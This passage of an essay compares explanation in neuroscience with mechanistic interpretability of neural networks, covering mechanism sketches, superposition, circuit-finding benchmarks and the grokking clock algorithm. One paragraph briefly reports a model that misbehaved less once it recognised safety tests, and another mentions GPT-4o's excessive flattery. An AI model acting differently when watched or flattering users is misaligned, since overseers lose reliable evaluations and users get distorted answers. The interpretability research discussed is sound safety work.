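Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, set a related condition for mathematical models. A model explains something only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or other features of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations in it. Take this model of the full adder:

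p = A xor B

sum = p xor carry-in

In the five-gate adder, one wire carries p and a gate computes the sum from it, but the majority-gate adder has no wire that carries p. The model predicts both adders' sums perfectly, but on Kaplan and Craver's view it explains only the five-gate adder. The distinction is useful because an engineer who relied on the model to repair the majority-gate adder would look for a part that doesn't exist.

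It is less clear how much of a model has to correspond. According to Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Kaplan requires only one variable and one relation to do so, but also holds that a model explains better as it includes more relevant detail about the mechanism. Ross's counterexample is a type of model that describes a neuron's firing with two variables:

dV/dt = f(V, n)

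dn/dt = g(V, n)

Here V represents whatever raises the neuron's voltage, and n represents whatever brings it back down. Neurons with different ion channels can show the same overall pattern in V and n. Ross argues that the model explains behaviour they share without describing any of their channels.

Kaplan and Craver could reply that V and n represent real causes in each neuron, so the model passes the minimal test. But a test this easy excludes few models that anyone would defend. The claim that more detail improves an explanation is harder to maintain, because listing one neuron's channels would not help explain what that neuron has in common with neurons that have different channels.

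### Models without matching parts

Weiskopf thinks some models explain behaviour even though their parts don't match parts of the brain. His main examples are three computer models of how people recognise and classify things. ALCOVE stores every example it is given and puts a new object in the category whose examples are most similar to it. It gives more weight to the features that matter for the task, such as colour or size. SUSTAIN works similarly but merges examples into clusters. JIM recognises an object from the simple solids that make it up, such as blocks and cones, and how they are arranged.

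The weights in ALCOVE represent attention, but the brain may have no single place where attention affects classification. A model of sentence comprehension has a limited supply of "activation", which stands for a mixture of neurotransmitter function, metabolism and connectivity. The units in JIM synchronise their firing through links that carry signals infinitely fast. This is impossible, and JIM's creators called the assumption "clearly incorrect".

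According to Weiskopf, psychological models are explanatory because they show how performance would change if the inputs or task changed, or if the system were damaged. Psychologists can also use behaviour to choose between models. He allows that some models may be sketches of mechanisms, but expects that adding detail to others will only produce more functional parts that don't match the anatomy.

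Povich replies that a part of a mechanism can be spread across the brain, which makes it harder to find but no less real. He accepts that JIM can't run without its infinitely fast links, but says they explain nothing and are only placeholders for whatever synchronises real neurons. He seems right about the links, since JIM's success doesn't show how neurons synchronise. The attention weights are a better example for Weiskopf, because changing them predicts how people will classify things.

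Much of the remaining disagreement is about how scattered a single part of a mechanism can be. Weiskopf objects that if parts can be spread over most of the cortex, it is unclear what "mechanism" still means. Povich answers that a mechanism must at least be organised, unlike a mere heap. This keeps the word meaningful, but nearly any true model of how someone thinks would then describe a mechanism, so the mapping requirement would exclude much less than it first seemed to. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, another blog post, leaves open how far psychological and neural models can disagree about causes before someone has to reconcile them.

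### What question does the explanation answer?

Shapiro (2017), in *Mechanism or Bust?*, defends functional analysis with Sternberg's experiment. If Sternberg was right, participants took as long to say "yes" as to say "no" because they checked the whole list in both cases. Identifying the neurons that did the checking would add nothing to this explanation.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with Shapiro about questions that ask why one thing happened rather than another. Rumana also allows that an explanation of a general type of behaviour can leave out the parts, which may differ between individuals. But a complete explanation of one person's response on one occasion has to include everything that made a difference to it, both the parts and what they did. Piccinini and Craver's argument is therefore stronger in this case.

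Rumana offers a different way to keep functional analysis separate from mechanistic explanation. A psychologist wants to explain why participants respond correctly, and correctness depends partly on things outside them. Marks on paper form digits, the digits stand for numbers, and the experimenter's instructions make one lever the right answer. If tasks exist independently of whoever performs them, a functional analysis describes how the steps inside a participant match the structure of the task, which a description of the mechanism alone would omit. Rumana doesn't try to prove that tasks are independent, but suggests that the dispute over mechanism sketches may depend on whether they are.

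The simulated chip with a broken transistor supports part of this argument, because nobody can tell that its totals are wrong without knowing that it should add. But psychology could have a subject of its own and still need neural evidence, because some of its questions are about what happens inside people, such as whether they check the whole list and whether they check it one number at a time.

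Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that some explanations in neuroscience itself don't describe mechanisms. One example is normalisation, in which a neuron's response depends on its input relative to the input of a whole group:

response = input / (constant + total input to the group)

With a constant of 10, an input of 10 in a group with a total of 40 gives a response of 10/50, or 0.20. If every input becomes ten times stronger, the response rises only to 100/410, or about 0.24. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates, and normalisation lets it use that range to signal how its input compares with the others. Neurons in different systems can normalise through different biophysical mechanisms. Chirimuuta argues that efficient coding, the economical transmission of information, explains why neurons normalise, and that the details of each mechanism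 add little to this explanation.

Asking why neurons perform a particular computation is like asking why a cash register adds. An efficient-coding explanation still depends on evidence that the neurons perform the computation and that it benefits them. One test is whether they adjust the computation when the typical input changes, as they should if its purpose is to make good use of their response range. *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (Egan, 2017) describes a related form of explanation, which specifies the mathematical function a system computes and explains how computing it gives the system an ability in its normal environment. Hassenstein and Reichardt's account of how beetles detect motion is an example.

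### Has brain imaging decided between theories?

If functional analyses are sketches, brain data should help researchers choose between them. In 2006, the cognitive psychologist Max Coltheart argued that brain imaging had not yet produced any data that could do so. His claim covered only the data so far, so one clear counterexample would refute it.

Coltheart helped develop a model in which reading aloud has two routes. One looks up whole words and can handle irregular ones like "yacht". The other applies rules for pronouncing letters and can handle invented words like "slint". The model's supporters point to people whose brain damage has mainly impaired one of these abilities. A scan that showed only which areas are active during reading would fit either one route or two. But evidence from brain damage can also be ambiguous, and Weiskopf cites a review by van Orden and colleagues arguing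 that for any two supposed cognitive functions, some pattern of lesions can separate them.

To answer Coltheart, researchers need theories that predict different brain-scan results. Povich, who doesn't mention Coltheart, describes two studies that try to meet this need. In the first, from 2006, Hayworth and Biederman tested an assumption behind JIM. They relied on the fact that a brain area usually responds less to the second of two pictures if both activate it in the same way. They divided line drawings of objects into complementary halves, which had no lines in common. In some pairs, both halves showed all the same parts of the object, while in others they showed different parts.

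| What the area represents | Same parts, different lines | Different parts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual lines and corners | No reduction | No reduction |
| Parts | Reduction | No reduction |
| The object as a whole | Reduction | Reduction |
| Observed result | Reduction | No reduction |

The result came from an area involved in object recognition, and it fits only the second prediction. This is the kind of evidence Coltheart wanted, though it concerns what one area represents. It doesn't show that people recognise objects the way JIM does, because other theories based on parts make the same prediction.

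In the second study, Davis, Love and Preston (2012) compared SUSTAIN with ALCOVE. People in a scanner learned whether each of eight cartoon beetles lived in hole A or hole B. Six beetles followed a simple rule, such as thick legs for hole A, and two were exceptions. Both models predict more errors for the exceptions. SUSTAIN also predicts that people will recognise the exceptions more strongly, but ALCOVE does not, because it stores every beetle separately.

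The researchers used each model to calculate how recognition and error should change from trial to trial, then looked for brain activity that changed in the same way. In the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, activity matched both of SUSTAIN's predictions but only one of ALCOVE's, the one about errors. Povich takes this as evidence for SUSTAIN.

This study is weaker evidence against Coltheart than the first. The models disagree about how well people will recognise the exceptions, which a memory test could measure without a scanner. A supporter of ALCOVE could say that the recognition signal it predicts is in another part of the brain. As with the transistors that seemed tuned to brightness, a correlation doesn't show what a region's activity is for.

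### Behaviour first or brain first?

John Krakauer, David Poeppel and three colleagues argued in a 2017 paper that neuroscientists should analyse behaviour in detail before they look for its neural causes. Stimulating or silencing neurons can show that those neurons affect a behaviour, but not what they compute. On this view, researchers need an account of what the animal is doing before they can interpret such experiments.

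The neuroscientist György Buzsáki recommends nearly the opposite in *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019). He complains that neuroscience took terms such as "imagination" and "volition" from philosophy and psychology, with little guarantee that each corresponds to a particular brain mechanism. He would start with a well-defined pattern of neural activity and then look for the behaviour that goes with it. One such pattern is the sharp wave ripple, a brief event in the hippocampus that he has studied in detail.

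Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that even Buzsáki doesn't work this way. He describes ripples as a way to search past experience and predict possible outcomes, but that interpretation comes from ideas about behaviour, not from the ripples' timing. They also doubt that anyone would have measured the graded lengths of nerve fibres in the owl's brainstem so precisely without already knowing that owls locate prey by sound.

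Poeppel and Adolfi agree that everyday psychological terms can be too vague, but they point out that language researchers have replaced them with smaller units, such as syllables, and have begun to find their neural counterparts. They don't expect neuroscience simply to replace psychology. They think both fields may have to change their concepts, as physics did before it could be unified with chemistry.

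Poeppel and Adolfi overstate their case when they use the microprocessor study to argue that inferring a chip's algorithm from its hardware is impossible, extremely difficult or a matter of luck. Engineers do it regularly, but they rely on a library of likely functions, which supports Poeppel and Adolfi's more modest claim that successful bottom-up work depends on background knowledge. Hubel and Wiesel's accidental discovery of cells that respond to lines supports Buzsáki's position better, though they already knew that the cells were part of the visual system.

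These positions lead to different expectations about a project that maps or records a nervous system first and looks for its functions later.

| Position | What the project should produce | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Piccinini and Craver | Parts that complete existing psychological explanations | A well-tested explanation whose steps match no parts, even scattered ones |
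| Weiskopf | Parts that often cut across the steps of good psychological models | Good models whose steps regularly match distinct parts |
| Coltheart | Little that decides between psychological theories | Repeated cases in which brain data decide between theories that behaviour cannot separate |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Causes and correlations that are hard to interpret until someone analyses the behaviour | Functions found in neural data that later studies of behaviour confirm |
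| Buzsáki | New categories that describe behaviour better than the old terms | New categories that predict behaviour no better than the old terms |
| Poeppel and Adolfi | Discoveries mainly where researchers already have ideas about function | Functions recovered without such ideas |

The last prediction is hard to test, because a critic can always find some background knowledge behind a successful discovery. A fairer test would vary that knowledge by giving one team complete recordings and wiring for an unfamiliar chip, and another team a description of the chip's task but only a tenth of the data. The chip's designers could judge both teams' explanations of how it works, which nobody can yet do for a brain. If the first team did as well as the second, Poeppel and Adolfi's position would look much weaker.

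## What changes when every weight can be read and altered

A trained network's weights give the strength and sign of every connection, and a computer can calculate every unit's activation for any input. Researchers have spent decades trying to collect this kind of data from *C. elegans*. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes neural networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves" and therefore thinks they should be a good deal easier to understand than living things. How much easier depends on which of the obstacles to understanding living things are absent in networks.

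| | Worm or fly | Simulated 6502 | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection strengths | Mostly unknown | Known | Known |
| Noise | Yes | None | None with fixed random choices |
| Signals outside the wiring | Peptides and monoamines | None | None |
| Recording | Some neurons, for a limited time | Everything | Everything |
| Lesions | Often permanent | Reversible | Reversible |
| Stimuli | Limited by the animal and the apparatus | Three games without a player | Any input, but too many to try |
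| Library of likely functions | Small | Large | Small |
| Designer's plan | None | Complete | Layout and training procedure only |
| Functions spread over many parts | Often | Mostly within modules | Often |
| Size | 302 neurons in the worm | 3,510 switching transistors | 175 billion weights in GPT-3 |

A language model usually picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, but a researcher can fix the random choices and repeat a run. Nothing in the model corresponds to a peptide that drifts to distant cells. The worm's chemical state changes which synapses matter at a given moment, and the model has a rough counterpart to this. A transformer, the design behind most language models, recalculates for every input how much each word affects the others, so its effective connections differ from one sentence to the next. Researchers can see these changes, unlike those in the worm.

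Researchers can also delete a part, watch what happens and restore it from a copy. They can run any input they choose, but they can't try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ different inputs just ten pieces long. Researchers still have to decide which ones to try, as Jonas and Kording did when they chose three games.

### A small network with nothing hidden

The worm's wiring diagram is consistent with many patterns of signalling because it omits the strengths, signs and timing of the connections. A neural network's weights include all of these, so they determine a single response to each input. But the data from the chip were just as complete, and the standard analyses still failed to explain how the chip worked.

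A network of three hidden units shows how this can happen. Let s be the number of its inputs A, B and carry-in that are 1. The units compute

h₁ = max(s, 0)

h₂ = max(s − 1, 0)

h₃ = max(s − 2, 0)

and the outputs are

sum = h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃

carry-out = h₂ − h₃

| s | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Carry-out | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
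| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is a full adder, but none of its hidden units is an xor or majority gate, and h₂ and h₃ each contribute to both outputs. The unit h₃ corrects both outputs when all three inputs are 1. Without it, the sum would be −1 and the carry-out would be 2. A tuning curve would show that h₃ responds only when all three inputs are 1, but not that it corrects the outputs, so h₃ would look like a detector for that case. The size of a single weight also means little, because doubling everything that goes into h₂ and halving the weights that leave it would not change any output.

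Someone studying a trained network knows exactly what each part does, as a chip engineer does, but has little comparable to the engineer's library of likely functions and design conventions. One can still recognise the adder above from its eight possible inputs, but a language model has far more inputs, and nobody has a list of the functions to look for.

### Features that share units

Trained networks can also represent more properties than they have units. Suppose two units, whose activations can be negative, have to represent three properties. Each property can have its own direction in the plane of the two activations:

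property 1: (1, 0)

property 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

property 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a property, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that property's direction and adds the results. If only property 1 is present, the three checks give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative values leaves the right answer. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and no property can be detected. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works when few properties occur together, but a tuning curve for either unit would show a confusing mixture of properties.

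A unit in a neural network, like a neuron in the brain, can carry several signals at once, whereas a wire in a chip carries one bit at a time. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of dopamine neurons, which respond both to how valuable a stimulus is and to how much it stands out. Ba's team separated the two signals with a sparse autoencoder, an artificial network that represents activity as a combination of a few components at a time. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders on language models. Ba notes that a person usually has to label the components, and asks whether they are the true ones. Access to every weight doesn't answer this question, because the same activity can often be divided up in several ways.

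### For and against starting with the parts

In 2020, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues proposed seriously studying individual neurons and even individual weights. The Transmitter quotes them asking what would emerge if researchers spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. They also conjectured that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. If so, this tracing could eventually supply the missing library of functions.

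*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this approach, which looks for the roles of a network's components, from one that starts with a concept and looks for components that match it. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against the first approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare networks to the weather, which nobody predicts by following every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, they say, the model could probably have been much smaller.

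A model's size doesn't prove that it can't be explained briefly. A telephone directory can't be shortened much, but a paragraph can explain how to find a number in it. Similarly, a model might store millions of facts and retrieve them all by one simple method. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument when they warn that short explanations leave out rare cases, where many of the risks are.

Some researchers would rather start with patterns of activity across many units, and use these to detect or change traits such as honesty. But nobody has a list of useful quantities for language models comparable to pressure and temperature in meteorology, and a search for familiar concepts can miss unfamiliar ones.

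Hendrycks and Hiscott also review a decade of methods that disappointed after early excitement, and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". Potts is more positive and lists several cases in which analysis led to better models, but he conceded in August 2025 that he could not cite a success story in AI safety. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without finding a circuit.

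A few months later, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said its interpretability team had given up on complete reverse engineering. The team now works on partial understanding and tests it on "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal. The paper's main example is Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in safety tests but had also become better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and they understood little else about the model's internals.

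This control is useful, but it is close to grounding an adder's inputs to keep its carry at 0, which someone could do without knowing what a carry is. It is also hard to be sure that such an intervention changes only what the researcher intended. Google DeepMind acknowledges this difficulty and doesn't claim that complete reverse engineering is useless. It found sparse autoencoders good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, though simpler methods usually did better once researchers knew what they were looking for.

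One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that demanding a predictable benefit discourages important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said how their theories would change the world. The paper's team does allow curiosity-driven projects, but aims to look for a proxy task after about two weeks. The study of the stomatogastric ganglion gives some support to both sides. It took 30 years and would have looked unproductive for much of that time, but researchers could always test whether the rhythm survived. The disagreement was prominent enough that Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed a conference programme around it in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

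### Four levels of factual recall

Some researchers want to borrow the missing theory from neuroscience. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that bottom-up investigators always make assumptions about matters such as which parts to study and which behaviours to measure. Unstated assumptions are harder to test. As a warning, they cite efforts to map the human brain's connections, which produced low-level descriptions but not the explanations of cognition that some had hoped for. The microprocessor is a better warning for people who study networks, because a brain map might fail to explain cognition simply for lack of data.

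Vilas and colleagues propose explaining a network at four levels, much like the ones that Marr and Poggio distinguished. They work through the example of recalling a fact:

| Level | Account of factual recall |
|---|---|
| Task | Given a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", supply the missing attribute, "Paris" |
| Algorithm | Raise the scores of attributes linked to the subject, the relation and the pair, combine the scores, and choose the highest |
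| Basic operations | Use stored pairs, in which a "key" detects a pattern in the input and a "value" adds the associated information |
| Implementation | Find layers of the network whose weights can act as keys and values |

"France" might raise the scores of "Paris" and "wine", while "capital" raises those of "Paris" and "Rome", giving "Paris" the highest total. This account predicts that certain weights will respond strongly to the subject, and that matching weights will raise the scores of its attributes. Vilas and colleagues recommend "severe tests", which a wrong explanation would probably fail. At a minimum, the predictions should differ from those for an untrained network. They also suggest trying methods on systems with a known design, an idea from Jonas and Kording.

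The levels make it easier to see what an explanation lacks. A study that identifies an important layer but not what the layer does fills in only part of the last row. But factual recall is a convenient example because people already know what a fact is and can write down the task. The framework offers less help with a computation that nobody has thought of.

### From a finding to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focus on the steps between a result and a claim about a mechanism. They first warn that every result depends partly on the method of measurement, then give five principles. The three-unit adder helps show why these principles are needed.

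Researchers should treat their choice of what to study as a hypothesis. Someone who studies the adder's units one at a time will give them odd labels, but the number of 1s explains all three. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still read out the details of a task from the population after excluding the neurons that respond selectively to those details.

Researchers should also distinguish the information a system contains from the information it uses. h₁ equals the number of 1s, so it is enough to determine the carry, but the carry-out receives nothing from h₁. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people classify the object.

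A third distinction is between affecting an outcome and having a particular role in producing it. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden change apparently disrupts other areas that the region connects to. In language models, lesions can instead understate a part's role, because later parts can partly compensate for its loss. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what a part does and predicting which quantities should change when it is removed. If h₃ corrects both outputs when all three inputs are 1, then removing it should lower the sum by 2 and raise the carry-out by 1 for that input, and change nothing for the others.

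The next principle is to find out how the roles depend on one another. When a mouse prepares a movement, activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts what it will do. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A list of the neurons involved would not show this.

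Finally, researchers should check what stays the same across conditions and reconsider what they chose to study. Rescaling h₂ changes the adder's weights but not its method. In language models, some circuits keep much the same algorithm during training while the components that carry it out change.

An investigator following these principles would not have announced a "Donkey Kong transistor", but would not have known to look for an adder either, because a researcher needs a hypothesis about a part's role before testing it. Hu and colleagues report no new experiments, so it is not yet known whether following the principles leads to better explanations.

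### Network statistics with stated ways to fail

*A Path Already Walked* (2026) proposes using the statistics that neuroscientists use to describe whole networks of connections. A transformer doesn't have just one such network, so researchers have to specify which components count as nodes, how to measure the connections, which inputs to use, what to compare the result with and which behaviour it should predict. Otherwise, a striking pattern may reflect only how they prepared the data.

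The paper lists eight claims and what would count against each. One is that a transformer has a "rich club", as the worm's nervous system does. The measure is

(density of connections among hubs) / (density expected among hubs in comparable random networks)

The claim fails if this ratio is no greater than 1, or if the hubs overlap with independently identified important components no more than expected by chance. Another claim is that control theory can identify which parts to alter to steer the model. That claim fails if experiments identify entirely different parts.

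Stating these conditions in advance improves on a loose comparison with brains, but *A Path Already Walked* reports no transformer experiments. Results from the worm are only partly encouraging. Researchers used control theory to pick out the neuron PDB before anyone knew what it did, but the communities and hubs in the wiring mostly did not match those in the measured signals.

### Is there one right way to divide a network?

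Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has a single true division into parts. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and the most useful level depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling an output or detecting deception. They also reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, because a mechanism can consist of large-scale patterns as well as single units. This removes part of the disagreement with Hendrycks and Hiscott, since the patterns they prefer could be parts of a mechanism, but it doesn't settle where to start looking.

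Several divisions can be correct, but some are wrong. One can describe the three-unit adder by its units or by the number of 1s, but saying that one of its hidden units computes A xor B would be false.

Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside a network and for the thing it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. These need different evidence, because a researcher can find a pattern that reliably influences the output and still be wrong about what it represents. They therefore want researchers to study behaviour alongside the internals, particularly unusual cases and patterns of error that could distinguish one algorithm from another.

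### More like a brain or a chip?

A trained network can be measured and altered with precision similar to a chip's, but it acquired its functions more like a brain did. Training keeps changes that reduce errors, and evolution keeps changes that help animals reproduce, but neither favours parts that are easy to label. Both can produce units with several jobs and parts that compensate for one another. Networks trained from different random starting points can also perform the same task with different weights, much as individual crabs produce the same rhythm with different conductances.

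Potts is right that people built these systems, but they didn't design the computations. They know the training task exactly. But a language model's task of predicting text is so broad that knowing it helps little in working out what any particular unit does. Knowing that a fly circuit detects motion narrows the possible roles of its neurons much more.

A network is harder to read than a brain or a chip in one way, because a unit's position within an ordinary layer carries no information. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes. In a brain, nearby neurons often have related functions, and the algorithm that sorted the 6502's transistors used the distances between them.

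Researchers can save copies of a network throughout training, or retrain it with different data, to see when a computation appears and what it depends on, whereas they can't rerun a crab's evolution. They can also look for the same circuits in many networks. If, as Olah and colleagues conjecture, similar circuits form in different networks, a circuit worked out in a small model could help researchers recognise it in a large one, just as knowing a logic gate helps them recognise it in an unfamiliar chip. If circuits vary too much between models, researchers will have to start largely from scratch each time.

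## Tests of the same inferences in artificial networks

Researchers can apply a standard neuroscience analysis to a trained network, derive a claim about how the network works, and check it with interventions that would be impossible in an animal. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes a programme of such tests, and *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (Lindsay and Bau, 2023) makes the same case. Lindsay prefers networks to a microprocessor as a test bed because their units, like neurons, add up weighted inputs and work in parallel. The Transmitter reports that she has since proposed merging several fields into one, "neural systems understanding", and that she thinks neuroscience would benefit most from the merger.

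Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. People who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it, and tidy test cases favour methods built to find tidy designs. She would judge a method by whether its explanations predict the results of new experiments. This is a reasonable standard, but researchers also need ground truth to tell how much of the mechanism a method missed.

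Neuroscientists comparing models of the brain often favour the network whose responses most resemble their recordings. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested this method by replacing the recordings with responses from a known network and checking whether the comparison identified the right architecture. The method's success varied and depended partly on the choice of images.

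### Networks built around known algorithms

One way to get ground truth is to write the algorithm first. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. But most of these weights are zero, and no features share units, so a method that works on these networks may fail on trained ones.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the network. During training, they replaced that part's activity on one input with its activity on another, and penalised any difference between the network's output and what the program would output if the value at that step were replaced in the same way. For example, if the part was supposed to hold a carry, replacing its activity with activity from an input with a carry should change the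 network's output just as setting the carry to 1 would change the program's.

This procedure alone lets unassigned parts also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replaced the activity of those parts and penalised any resulting change in the output. They built 86 networks this way. One network follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2, an early language model, and completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

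Researchers can test whether a circuit-finding method picks out the right connections. These link attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves out of the circuit those that hardly affect the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of removing each connection, all at once, from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several points. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that keeps as few parts as possible while preserving the behaviour.

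Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, a difference that earlier tests on circuits found by hand had not shown. ACDC and EAP-IG performed about equally well. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026) reran these methods on 16 networks, along with two new methods of their own. Their main score was the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The two new methods had median scores of about 0.95, and EAP-IG did slightly better.

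That sounds like near-perfect recovery, but the true circuit typically contains only 5.7 percent of the connections. In a network with 262 connections, about 15 belong to the circuit and 247 do not. With a score of 0.95, the average true connection ranks below about 12 false ones, almost as many as the whole circuit contains. Tan and colleagues also limited each method to as many connections as the true circuit has:

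| Method | Chosen connections that are correct | True connections found |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 71% | 56% |
| EAP | 60% | 59% |
| EAP-IG | 58% | 58% |
| Graph Circuit Learning (new) | 53% | 46% |
| Adapted PGExplainer (new) | 50% | 49% |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | 50% | 47% |
| Subnetwork probing, by part | 50% | 36% |

These are medians, so on a typical network the best methods find a little over half of the circuit. Each network is small and performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that fail here will not work on large language models. The ground truth may be slightly wrong, though, because some parts outside the intended circuits also affected the output when the researchers set activity to zero instead of replacing it.

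With Graph Circuit Learning, Tan and colleagues tried to give a method something like the chip engineer's experience. They trained it on 25 networks with known circuits, then applied it to new ones. It does not yet beat ACDC, but it found fewer true connections when they stopped it from combining information about neighbouring connections, which suggests that the arrangement of connections helps identify a circuit. Even a perfect result would be only a list of connections, and researchers would still have to work out what the circuit computes.

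### An algorithm found in the weights

One of the most complete explanations of a trained network is of a small transformer that adds numbers as on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorised these sums, and much later became accurate on the others too.

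The researchers found wave-like patterns in the weights and worked out that the network represents each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network would store the cosine and sine of each angle, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. It could then multiply them to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

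sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network gives each possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c), which is highest for the right one.

A single clock hand separates neighbouring answers poorly. If the right answer is 2 o'clock, it scores 1, but 1 and 3 o'clock each score 0.87. A second hand that turns five times as fast puts those neighbours 150 degrees from the right answer, where they score −0.87. Adding the two hands' scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other answer. The trained network used five different speeds.

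Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting the formula to the network's output scores, and it accounted for 95 percent of the variation in those scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on new sums fell, so whatever the formula omits was not helping the network. They knew the task completely and how to look for waves, but they learned from the weights that the network used trigonometry, so the study successfully worked from low-level data to an algorithm.

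It didn't establish how other networks add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks trained on the same task average the two points on the clock face instead of multiplying. For example, 9 and 5 add up to 2 on a clock, as do 0 and 2. The average of the first pair lies towards 7 o'clock and the average of the second towards 1 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Any two numbers that add up to 2 have their average on this line, so the line identifies the sum.

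The averaging method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, such as 10 and 4, because the average of their positions is the centre. The network then has to rely on hands turning at other speeds. The multiplying method doesn't have this problem, so researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether the network's confidence depends on the difference between the numbers. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks used several methods at once.

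These results complicate Olah and colleagues' conjecture that the same circuits recur in different networks, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls the universality hypothesis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that the different solutions to modular addition are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Both views can be right at different levels of detail, but predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong requires the more detailed description.

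### Selective units and decodable information

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed units from trained image-recognition networks and found that a unit's selectivity for one kind of image was a poor guide to how much removing it impaired performance. A strong response to one kind of image is therefore weak evidence that the network needs the unit to recognise that kind of image. Because they removed the units after training, the experiment does not show whether the networks needed selective units in order to learn.

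Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore intervened during training. They measured a unit's selectivity as

(response to its favourite class − average response to the others) / (sum of these two responses)

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) measured each unit's class selectivity with an index that is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They then trained networks with a penalty or a reward for selectivity. In one network, the penalty reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy. Rewarding selectivity made networks less accurate.

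Lindsay uses such findings to argue that neuroscientists came to rely on single-cell tuning partly because they could once record only one neuron at a time. But some selective units do matter. Hu and colleagues point to work by Bau and colleagues, who found units with recognisable meanings and changed a network's behaviour by manipulating them. Tuning curves can suggest which units to test, but researchers still need to manipulate those units to learn whether the network uses them.

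The same problem arises when researchers decode information from a whole population of units. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as a word's part of speech from the network's activity. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which language networks encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. Elazar and colleagues, also in 2021, removed decodable properties from a language model's activity and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably predict how much the model's predictions worsened when that property was removed.

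### Removing a part changes the others

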